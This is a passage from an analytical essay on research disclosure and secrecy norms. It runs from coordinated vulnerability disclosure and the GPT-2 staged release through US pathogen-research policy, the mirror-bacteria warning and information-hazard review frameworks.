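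Evans and colleagues answer the worry about scooping by pointing to classified laboratories. Scientists there may give up priority and public recognition, but they can receive higher pay, better equipment and the chance to study problems they could not study elsewhere. Evans and colleagues suggest confining the most dangerous experiments to a few such laboratories, or even one. That would compensate the scientists who worked there, but not those whose laboratories had to stop or outsiders who needed the results. Critics of nuclear secrecy, for example, have argued that it held back civilian nuclear power by limiting information to people in national security work and to firms large enough to afford the clearances.

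## Disclosure rules in computer security and early AI research, 2000–2023

Computer security researchers usually delay publication by about three months, whereas scientists in classified laboratories may never publish. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the product's maker first and the public after a fixed time. The practice is a compromise between telling only the maker, who can then ignore the flaw, and publishing at once, which may let criminals use the flaw before anyone can fix it.

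### From private report to public credit

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual sequence for coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. A finder reports a flaw privately, and the maker checks the report, decides how urgent it is, and develops and tests a fix. The finder and the maker then tell the public, and users install the fix. If many companies use the same faulty component, or the finder and the maker disagree, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.

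Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, has some of the best-known rules. Google Project Zero (2019) explains them as follows:

1. The team sends the maker a detailed private report with a deadline of 90 days.
2. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it.
3. A maker that commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline may get those extra days.
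4. Otherwise the team publishes at the deadline, whether or not there is a fix.

If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days. Each step changes who bears the cost.

| Step | Finder | Maker | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Writes it, often unpaid, and may be scooped while waiting | Gets a free warning but must check it | Remain at risk without knowing |
| Deadline | Knows the latest date of publication | Must pay for a fix soon or face bad publicity | Probably get a fix sooner, but face more danger if the maker is late |
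| Fix | May help to test it | Pays its engineers | Must install it |
| Publication | Gets the credit | May be embarrassed | Learn of the risk, though attackers learn of it too |

A deadline limits how long a rival has to publish first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a finder who is scooped loses 40 units, like the lab in the earlier worked example, and that there is a 3% chance each month that someone else publishes the same flaw. With a three-month deadline, the chance of being scooped is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%, so the finder's expected loss is 3.5 units. If the maker can keep the finder waiting for two years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, and the expected loss to 21 units.

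Makers usually credit the finder in their public notice, which reduces the loss further. If the finder kept half the credit even when a rival published first, the expected loss over three months would fall to about 1.7 units.

For more than a decade before Project Zero, its researchers let software makers decide when flaws would be disclosed. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within Project Zero's 90-day deadline and another 238 in the extra 14 days. The team published the other 60 without a fix. These results have no control group, and makers may respond faster to Google than they would to a student. Some makers have moved Project Zero's reports ahead of reports from people who set no deadline, so part of the benefit may come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

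Independent evidence also suggests that the prospect of publication speeds up fixes. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to release a fix, and that instant disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. But according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited found that releasing working attack code before a fix gave criminals a head start and did not make companies release fixes faster. The studies looked at different kinds of disclosure. A description of a flaw can embarrass its maker into fixing it while leaving attackers much of the work of exploiting it, whereas finished attack code does that work for them. Because the second study included only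 exploited flaws, it also could not count those that makers fixed before anyone attacked them.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the maker, the product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) presented this as a way to get fixes to users sooner, but the announcement also gives the finder a dated public claim to the discovery without revealing the flaw. The team was still posting these announcements in November 2026.

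### The Boston subway

Researchers who report a flaw to a product's maker also give the maker a chance to sue before they go public. In the spring of 2008, four MIT students studied Boston's transit fare cards for a class taught by Ronald Rivest, who had briefly stopped mailing his RSA paper in 1977. They found that anyone with a cheap magnetic-stripe writer could put up to $655.36 on a paper ticket. Three of them planned to present the work on 10 August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. They planned to leave out details that others would need to copy the attack.

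The students gave the transit agency, the MBTA, very little notice before their talk. The Tech's *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008) reports that they asked Rivest to contact the agency in late July and that he got through only on the 31st, ten days before the talk. Researchers usually waited at least a month before disclosing flaws, and longer for hardware. On 4 August two of the students and Rivest met a transit detective and an FBI agent, and the students left believing they had settled the matter. Four days later, around the time they delivered a confidential report on the flaws, they learned the MBTA was suing them.

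A judge ordered the students not to reveal anything that would materially help someone get round the fare system, and they cancelled the talk. The MBTA wanted the ban to last five months, the time it expected to need for repairs. On 19 August another judge refused this request and lifted the order. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defended the students without charge, reported that the court thought the agency was unlikely to win under the federal law against computer intrusion.

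By then convention-goers already had the slides, and the lawsuit had revealed more than the talk would have, because the MBTA had attached the confidential report to its public court filings. Ryan, one of the students, recalls in *MBTA Security Analysis* that the report contained the crucial details they had left out of the talk.

The students could not give their talk, but they paid no legal fees. After the case ended, they agreed to help the MBTA repair the system, without pay according to Smeallie and Silverglate (2009). The agency had spent public money on a lawsuit that publicised the system's weakness. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who thought the students could have handled the disclosure more gracefully, told The Tech that the agency should simply have asked them for more time.

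### The car immobiliser

The researchers in the English case had given far more notice. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham studied Megamos Crypto, a chip that lets a car recognise its own key. The chip's algorithm was secret. Having a laboratory extract it would have cost about €50,000, so they worked it out from a €1,000 commercial product for making car keys. They found three weaknesses, one of them in the algorithm itself, and wanted to publish the algorithm to explain that weakness.

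Researchers who had found weaknesses in the Megamos Crypto car immobiliser chip told its manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish at the USENIX Security conference. Volkswagen, which used the chip in millions of cars, learned of the paper only in May 2013. The company sued, and on 25 June the High Court in London temporarily barred the researchers from publishing key sections. The judge, Colin Birss, recognised the high value of academic free speech but weighed against it "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", according to Communications of the ACM.

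Birss criticised the authors for refusing to remove the disputed part or wait a little longer, and called their appeal to responsible disclosure a self-justification. In a critique of the ruling, reprinted at length by the law blog barnoldlaw (2013), Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson thought Birss had misunderstood the practice. Researchers set a publication date at the start, usually six months away for hardware, because manufacturers otherwise have little reason to act. These authors had already waited longer than usual, and anyone else could have extracted the algorithm the same way.

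Birss had a point about the cars, though, because a fix might require a new key or new parts for each owner, as with Shevlane and Dafoe's master-keyed locks. A missed deadline could therefore leave cars exposed for years. Birss also noted that the authors could still announce that the system was breakable without publishing the disputed section. But that would have removed the paper's main scientific value, which was to explain to other researchers exactly what had gone wrong.

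The authors withdrew the paper, and Verdult spoke at the conference without presenting the findings. They also posted a cryptographic hash of the paper, a string of characters computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. The hash would let them prove later that they had finished the paper by 2013. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege labelled the string a "historical claim". As the protein races suggest, though, such proof might not have fully protected their credit.

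The paper appeared in August 2015. According to Bitdefender, the authors had removed a single sentence, and software containing the algorithm had been on the internet since 2009. The Dutch law firm SOLV quotes the paper as reporting that measures had meanwhile dealt with two of the three weaknesses when the chip was badly configured. The delay gave Volkswagen two years, but how much safer it made customers is unclear, since a thief could have bought the same software as the researchers. It also gave car owners less chance to learn of the danger and buy another lock.

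The authors lost two years of citations and discussion, and their universities had to defend a lawsuit. Carolina and Paterson expected the ruling to make foreign researchers wary of British co-authors and to discourage newcomers, who could spend months on a project and then be unable to publish it. They did not measure either effect. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten recalled in Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* that the recording industry had threatened to sue his group in 2001 over a paper on CD copy protection. The group withdrew the paper, went to court, and published it later that year with help from EFF and USENIX.

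### Bounties and legal protection

Some companies pay bug bounties to people who report flaws in their products. A bounty compensates finders for work they would otherwise do for free, and gives them a reason to sell a flaw to its maker instead of to criminals. But some programmes forbid finders to publish without permission. The company is then paying for silence as well as the report, and an academic might prefer the publication to the money.

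Most security researchers do not seem to report flaws for the bounties. In a survey for a working group convened by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, 92% of 414 researchers said they generally coordinated disclosure in some way. Only 15% expected a bounty, while 70% expected regular communication. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* reports that six in ten worried about legal trouble. The NTIA concluded that this fear does not stop disclosure altogether but may push researchers away from their preferred method. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may publish without warning or say nothing.

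A company can remove much of this fear by promising not to sue researchers who follow its rules. In May 2022 the US Justice Department also told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the computer intrusion law for good-faith security research. The policy has no force in an English court, and it would not have stopped the Boston lawsuit, because the MBTA brought a civil case.

### GPT-2 and staged release

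AI researchers borrowed the idea of delaying disclosure from computer security, but their field had no equivalent of the software maker who fixes the flaw during the delay. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fluently enough to produce a plausible news story. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation cheaply or fill social media with automated posts. It released the model in four stages, each version having more parameters (the values a model learns in training) than the last.

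| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with universities that studied how convincing people found the text and how extremists might use it. OpenAI meant the delay to give others time to prepare, for example by building software to detect machine-written text.

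In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced that he had built his own version of OpenAI's full GPT-2 model and would release it. He decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he didn't want to undermine an early attempt at caution. His version turned out to be much weaker than the original, so his restraint probably kept little from the public. In August, six months after OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that the model was so easy to copy that withholding it did little good. OpenAI released its own full model less than three months later.

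OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" during the staged release. Hagendorff doubted that this finding settled much, because the monitoring focused on online communities and would have missed people who kept their plans private or sophisticated groups that took their time. The largest model was also unavailable for most of the period, so the finding might mean either that the fears were exaggerated or that the delay had worked.

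Many researchers were scornful from the start. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, suggested that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to get press coverage. OpenAI did get the coverage, and probably more of it than a quiet release would have brought. This makes GPT-2 an odd case of restraint, though it does not show that the company's fears were insincere. OpenAI had also published a paper in February and kept the credit for the result. The burden fell more on researchers who wanted to test or build on the full model, because they had to wait or train their own.

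Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, praised OpenAI's effort to study the consequences but noted that it was voluntary and that few organisations could afford to copy it. A university group with a similar model would have had to find its own partners and pay for its own monitoring.

### The debate on norms for AI papers

The quarrel over GPT-2 led others to ask what rules the field should have. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, thought that people who disagreed about openness often really disagreed about facts. They might differ on how likely misuse was, on whether a delay would prevent it, or on how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. Someone who thought GPT-2 harmless could still favour withholding it as practice for later models. Whittlestone and Ovadya set out five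 questions for the field:

- What are the options for releasing research?
- When should researchers use each one?
- What process should govern the choice?
- Who should take part in it?
- Who should manage all this, and who should fund it?

The first question is what to release, when, and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that few AI researchers published everything anyway, often leaving out code, data or trained models for practical or commercial reasons. A laboratory could therefore claim to be preventing misuse when it was protecting its business, and Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that established outside procedures would make this excuse harder to use. They did not say how such procedures would be funded, although computer security and biology both relied on institutions that needed funding.

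The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that strict norms could create a "black market" for research, where papers that journals had rejected as too risky would circulate without criticism from mainstream experts. The institute argued that this was unlikely on a large scale, because most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need recognised publications to advance. That need is also why withholding work can harm a researcher's career. It would deter AI researchers less than the institute supposed, since they routinely post papers online before review and can build a reputation that way.

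The institute also worried that new rules would fall hardest on young researchers in countries with little AI research, who might not know what the major conferences expected. To prevent bias, it suggested that publishers keep a public list of the papers they rejected and why. For a paper rejected as dangerous, such a list could create an attention hazard.

Conferences adopted much milder rules. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, asked authors to discuss any ethical issues their papers raised and reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. An impact statement takes some time to write but does not delay the paper or threaten its priority, so the burden on the author is small. It probably also does little to limit the spread of hazardous information,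 since the author writes it after finishing the work and then publishes both. The Montreal institute feared that the statement might become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included questions about harm.

### MIRI and Conjecture

Two organisations went much further than the conferences and made secrecy routine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how to keep highly capable AI under human control. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that results from its new research would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. One reason was that a better understanding of how AI systems reason might also help someone build a more powerful one. Soares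 also wanted researchers to follow ideas without first worrying whether they were safe to share, or spending months writing them up for outsiders.

Soares openly listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would get less feedback from visitors and outside scholars, and those scholars could not use its results. Donors would have trouble telling whether the work deserved their money. The rule also put a burden on individual staff that grew the longer they stayed. A researcher who left after several years might have no papers to show an employer and no easy way to prove what the unpublished work contained.

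At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it private, had made too little progress, and that its leaders were looking for other approaches. By 2024 it had moved its main effort to public communication and policy. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure by cutting researchers off from criticism, but the problems were also very hard. Without seeing the work, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed, or whether MIRI kept anything dangerous from spreading.

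Leahy, who had decided against releasing his version of GPT-2, later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In July 2022 it published an information-hazard policy with three levels of disclosure. Named individuals could share secret information only with one another, private information could circulate within a defined group, and anyone could see public information. Conjecture could set the level for each project, whereas MIRI had one default for a whole programme of research. This let Conjecture publish some of its studies of how language models work internally, and its researchers could get credit and feedback for that work.

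The levels still made collaboration harder. People who did not know about a secret project could not spot its mistakes or volunteer to help, and job applicants could judge the company only by its public work. In 2023 Conjecture turned to a plan for building AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, but at first described it only in outline. That year anonymous critics wrote that the company's published research was weak and the new plan vague. Conjecture could not answer them with any better work it had kept private.

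## Government rules and abandoned research in biology, 2023–2026

MIRI and Conjecture wrote their own rules on secrecy. Most American biologists who study dangerous microbes depend on federal grants, and the government changed its rules for them three times between 2024 and 2026.

The changes began in March 2023, when NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, reviewed the policies of 2012 to 2017. The board found that they caught only a small fraction of the relevant work, did not involve individual researchers early enough and told the public little, according to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025). It wanted a wider scope, consistent definitions, and clearer and faster guidance. Widening the scope conflicts with giving faster guidance unless someone pays for more reviewers, because it sends more projects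 to committees that were already slow.

| Rules | Who decides | Who does the paperwork | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of May 2024 | The funding agency, with a department-level review of the riskiest work | The researcher and the institution's review committee | Loss of federal funding |
| Executive order of May 2025 | NIH's leaders, under White House instructions | NIH staff and grant holders, who search their own projects | Suspension or termination of the grant |
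| Policy of July 2026 | The funding agency, after advice from an independent board, but it may not fund work that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research | The researcher, the review committee and a designated official at the institution | Loss of current grants and a ban of up to five years on new ones |

### A policy overtaken by an order

The 2024 policy combined the government's separate reviews of dual-use research and of enhanced pandemic pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had campaigned against the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the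 public detailed information about the risky projects.

COGR, an association of research institutions, warned that the policy vastly expanded the number of agents, toxins and types of experiment that needed review. It expected substantial new burdens on researchers, committees and administrators. COGR had a reason to stress these burdens because its members would have to carry them, but NSABB had asked for the wider scope.

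The institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, until 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline. Meanwhile, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies that the 2024 policy was meant to replace still applied to the research it would have covered. Laboratories could not tell which forms to fill in, and much of their preparation may have been wasted.

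The order also stopped some research immediately by ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China and suspending it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The definition that NIH sent to grant holders, quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), covered research on an infectious agent or toxin that involved "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". It set no minimum for the increase.

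NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, gave grant holders until the end of the month to check their own work. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, they also had to report related work that NIH did not fund, including unfunded collaborations. Unlike the 2014 pause, which exempted ten projects on flu or MERS, the suspension allowed no exceptions.

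### The projects that NIH stopped

NIH asked the staff of its infectious disease institute to list projects that might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The staff removed the projects that they judged not to meet it. NIH called that judgement inappropriate in a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The decision therefore moved from people who knew the projects to an official who had to show that NIH had obeyed the executive order. As with the wartime secrecy orders, an official in that position has little reason to let a doubtful project continue.

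The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Memoli had written to the White House about another 172 awards that NIH might suspend. When NIH checked grants under the 2012 policy, it picked out only ten projects. The two searches covered different sets of grants, but the new one was much broader.

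Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics. It kills many people, but scientists do not generally expect it to cause a sudden dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it. NIH had also stopped some studies of antibodies the body makes against deadly viruses, although these did not involve direct work with a pathogen. Some of the projects may have carried risks that are not obvious from a short description, but these examples suggest that the search caught a good deal of fairly safe work.

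A long pause can also let other laboratories publish first. The 1974 genetics pause was worldwide, but the 2025 pause stopped only work funded by the US government, so groups elsewhere could continue working on the same questions. The suspended projects have already lost more than eight months. In the protein research races that Hill and Stein studied, a paper published eight months after its rival drew about half the citations. Students and postdoctoral researchers may lose even more, because their contracts can run out before the pause ends.

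Biosecurity researchers disagreed about the order. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported it, while other experts thought its wording could stop low-risk studies with large benefits. Some critics had wanted stricter controls for years and argued, according to Reason (2025), that the earlier policies had failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

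### The policy of July 2026

The new policy covers any biological agent that could be made more dangerous in one of seven ways, whereas the 2012 policy applied only to listed agents. The new policy bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that only has the potential to achieve one of them can receive federal money if the independent board agrees that it stays outside the prohibited category.

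Under the prohibition, a laboratory's plan to reduce risk must change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place; better containment is not enough. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in facilities and training to make such research safe. His argument is strongest for accidents, because a secure building does little to prevent misuse of a method once the laboratory has published it. A funder could address misuse separately by limiting what the laboratory publishes.

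Under the US Government policy, reviewers should consider whether information from a project could itself cause harm. Safeguards may include telling a journal about the work before submitting the manuscript, and authors may also have to describe precautions that their funder required. These conditions resemble the one the National Science Foundation attached to Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant in 1980, though the new policy does not set a time limit for withholding results. It only encourages journals to create their own review procedures.

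Researchers must keep checking their work after they receive a grant. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their grants and face a ban of up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their projects raise no concern. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, so universities have their own reason to be cautious.

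Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, objected that researchers may be unable to predict what an experiment will produce, which is the reason for doing it. The Australian mousepox study is a good example. A duty to stop when such a surprise occurs is reasonable, but a penalty for failing to recognise one may deter people from starting. Suppose that a laboratory sees a 2% chance that officials will later say it missed a dangerous result, and that a five-year ban would cost it 500 units. The expected penalty is

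0.02 × 500 = 10 units.

The laboratory would then avoid a project worth 8 units to it, even if the project were worth 100 to the public. These numbers are invented, but they show how a severe penalty can stop a project that nobody has prohibited.

Both supporters and opponents of tighter control complained about the wording. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, reported Lipsitch's view that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the policy was intended to discourage all research related to infectious diseases. In the longer Chinese version of the article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Segal worried that scientists would come to fear the consequences of doing research more than they valued its benefits to public health.

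NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the new board by saying that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work. This addresses a weakness of the bird flu reviews, in which NIH had a stake. However, the funding agencies set up the new board, and it can only make recommendations. It must report publicly on those recommendations each year, which provides some of the openness that NSABB and Lipsitch wanted.

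Institutions do most of the work the policy requires. They must set up committees, train researchers every year, keep records and report privately funded projects that fall within the policy's definitions. They get no separate budget for this. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow the rules, although ignoring them may harm an institution's chances of a federal grant later. Wider control of private research would probably need a new law.

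### Waiting for guidance

In December 2026 the old pause was still in force. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will end only when the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the independent board. The board was due within 90 days of the policy (by 18 October). The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days (17 November) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another.

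Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to federal research rules, has entries up to 16 November 2026 but lists no NIH guidance on this policy. In the same period, NIH published guidance for another biosecurity policy, on buying synthetic DNA, and consulted the public on new laboratory safety rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, NIH's official page on the subject, also describes the flagged projects as paused.

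The 40 or so projects suspended under the 2025 executive order therefore remain on hold, and NIH cannot yet apply the policy to them. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH has paused at least a few more since then. If the guidance comes out on 16 January 2027 and the board then takes its full 90 days, a project could restart in mid-April, nearly two years after the executive order. That assumes the laboratory has its documents ready, still has its staff, and wins the board's approval. The delay would be easier to justify if reviewers had first found each project dangerous, but NIH stopped them because they might be dangerous.

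### The warning about mirror life

The July 2026 policy also prohibits federal funding for mirror life. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and life on Earth builds its proteins and genes from only one form of each. A mirror organism would be made from the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a living mirror cell.

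In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary bacteria. They included Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist who had worked towards making a mirror cell herself. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so the group feared that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defences. The viruses and other predators that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. If it escaped and found enough to eat, it might spread through the environment with little to stop it.

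The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large research effort. It asked funders not to support work toward making one unless new evidence showed that mirror organisms would be safe. It did not ask scientists to stop making mirror-image molecules in general.

Nobody can test the central fear directly without making the organism. The argument therefore rests on what biologists know about immunity and ecology, and it could overstate or understate the danger. A mirror bacterium might starve, for example, because much of the food around it would have the wrong form, though the group judged that it might still find enough. Since a living organism can multiply and nobody could recall it, even a modest probability that the group is right is a strong reason not to build one.

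### Whether to publish the reasons

The scientists published their reasoning in full, with a technical report of about 300 pages. This created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because people who had never thought of mirror bacteria as dangerous could now read experts explaining why they might be. The hazard increased with how convincing the warning was.

The group could instead have privately warned the few laboratories that were interested. Szilard's private warnings in 1940 never reached McMillan and Abelson, and private warnings about mirror life would likewise have missed future students and funders. Keeping the warnings private would also have kept the argument from immunologists and ecologists who could find mistakes in it, and if the group had exaggerated the danger, scientists would have given up useful work for nothing.

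The idea of mirror life was also already public, and some scientists had presented it as an exciting goal. Withholding the warning would have left the idea in circulation without the reasons not to pursue it. Few people could misuse the warning soon, because no laboratory could yet make a mirror cell. A mirror bacterium would also make a poor weapon for most purposes, since it could harm its maker's own side. Publication looks right on balance for these reasons, but they will weaken as the necessary techniques get cheaper, and nobody will be able to withdraw the report then.

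Readers can also understand why a mirror organism would be dangerous without learning how to make one, so a general warning can stop before the methods. The Pennsylvania physicists could not separate the danger from the methods so easily in their chapter on the atomic bomb.

### Meetings, a funding ban and dissent

Scientists continued the discussion in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Deciding how far short of a mirror organism research should stop was harder than deciding whether to build one. Some of the molecular machinery that would help chemists make mirror-image medicines might also bring a mirror cell closer. A limit at the finished organism has little effect on today's laboratories but leaves less time to react. Setting the limit earlier gives more protection, but it would stop work that has other uses.

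A footnote to the US government's July 2026 policy places the creation of mirror organisms in the prohibited category. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, so a federally funded scientist could still model such an organism unless the project involved a country or institution on the government's list of concerns. When the policy appeared, no government had passed a law against making mirror life.

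Some scientists think a ban is premature, 虎嗅网 reports, and there is a fair case for waiting. Much could change in ten years, including what biologists know about the danger and possible defences, and an early ban might deter funders from supporting harmless mirror-image chemistry. Those who favour acting now can reply that a limit will be harder to agree on once companies have invested in the work and students have built careers on it. The warning also allowed for new evidence, so accepting it now does not rule out a later change. A footnote in a federal policy may be slower to change, though the White House must review the policy at least every four years.

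### What the scientists gave up

Researchers who abandoned mirror life lost a chance at fame and grants, but they kept most of what they had built. The skills needed to assemble an artificial cell are useful for work on ordinary cells, and their earlier papers still count. Adamala also gained some recognition for the warning, which rarely happens to a scientist who quietly withholds a result.

The 38 scientists who signed the warning asked funders to refuse projects aimed at creating mirror organisms but did not propose a way to replace the money. A charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has supported discussion of the risks, which helps the field decide what to do but does not pay laboratories for the projects they dropped. The sums were probably small because the work was at an early stage. The loss was also uneven, because many of the 38 had never planned to build a mirror cell and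 gave up nothing by signing.

The suspended tuberculosis projects show why timing matters so much. Suppose that a project will cost 100 units and produce results worth 150 to the laboratory. If the laboratory decides not to start, it loses the expected gain of 50. If officials stop the project after it has spent 60, only 40 units of spending remain, so the laboratory loses

150 − 40 = 110 units.

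Money already spent on a project cannot be recovered at any stage, but a nearly finished project has most of its benefits and few of its costs still to come, so the laboratory will fight harder to continue it. This is one reason a field may find it easier to give up a distant goal than a current experiment.

Early agreement has other advantages that would be hard to copy in other fields. Mirror life is a single, recognisable goal that few groups could pursue, and they can all give it up together without losing priority to a rival. Most tuberculosis research has no clear boundary of this kind, and the scientists whose grants NIH suspended had no say in where to draw one. But voluntary restraint binds only those who accept it. A laboratory with private money could still try to build a mirror cell, and if it succeeded, the scientists who had stopped would lose the credit without getting the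 safety they had stopped for.

Rules and penalties can restrain some people who would ignore an appeal. They can also address dangers nobody foresaw, such as the mousepox result, which a field cannot agree in advance to avoid. Such surprises may require a rule that stops the work while reviewers examine it, but the review has to end soon enough for harmless projects to survive.

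## Information-hazard policies and managed access in biology, 2022–2026

Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, deliberately looked for a dangerous result, whereas the Australian mousepox researchers had found theirs by accident. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. Its scientists had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but they had never considered that anyone might misuse MegaSyn, the AI model they used to design possible medicines.

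### The toxic molecules of 2022

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in a three-page commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, that they had used MegaSyn, software for designing medicines, to propose poisons instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. The researchers described the idea and the result in general terms and showed the details of their approach only to the journal's reviewers. They did not make any of the molecules or work out how to make them.

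Readers therefore had to trust the reviewers' judgment that the result was real. The omission reduced what Bostrom calls a data hazard but not the idea hazard, because anyone could now read that such software can design poisons. Urbina and colleagues admitted that erasing the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them.

Other experts disagreed about the danger. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe said the scientists were right to stop once they had demonstrated the threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, replied that past weapons programmes had often failed to turn theory into practice, so new rules might be premature. The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear unreasonable and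 noted that the world already has enough chemical weapons. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect drug-design software, but it didn't show that the molecules were toxic, because nobody had tested them. If the sceptics are right, publishing the warning did little harm and withholding the details protected very little.

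The restraint probably did the company little harm. MegaSyn was a commercial product, so the company already had a business reason to keep its workings private. The scientists still published their paper and briefed the White House science office. An academic group that withheld its code in the same way might have lost users and citations.

Urbina and colleagues also proposed limits for the whole field, such as a waiting list while someone checks a user's credentials, or an online interface that controls what a model will produce. These would burden other drug designers more than the company, which already controlled access to its own model. Urbina and colleagues also wanted universities to train science students to think about misuse. According to *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, good intentions and better training are not enough without attention to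 the social setting in which scientists work. Nobody at this company had asked about misuse until a conference organiser did.

### RAND's review framework

An information-hazard policy can make somebody ask that question routinely. In October 2025 Atanda and colleagues published a detailed example for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at RAND, an American research organisation. They designed it for hazardous information rather than hazardous experiments, and it covers subjects that federal rules treat only partly, such as AI in biology. The review has three stages:

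1. While writing a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a short form, usually in less than 30 minutes. If the project seems unlikely to produce hazardous information, the researcher can skip most of it. Otherwise the researcher describes the information, who might misuse it, how bad the harm could be, what good it might do, and how the team plans to reduce the risk and share the results.
2. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team answers 16 more detailed questions. This takes about an hour.
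3. At the end, before publication, the team repeats both forms. Managers compare the answers with the earlier ones to catch hazards that nobody expected.

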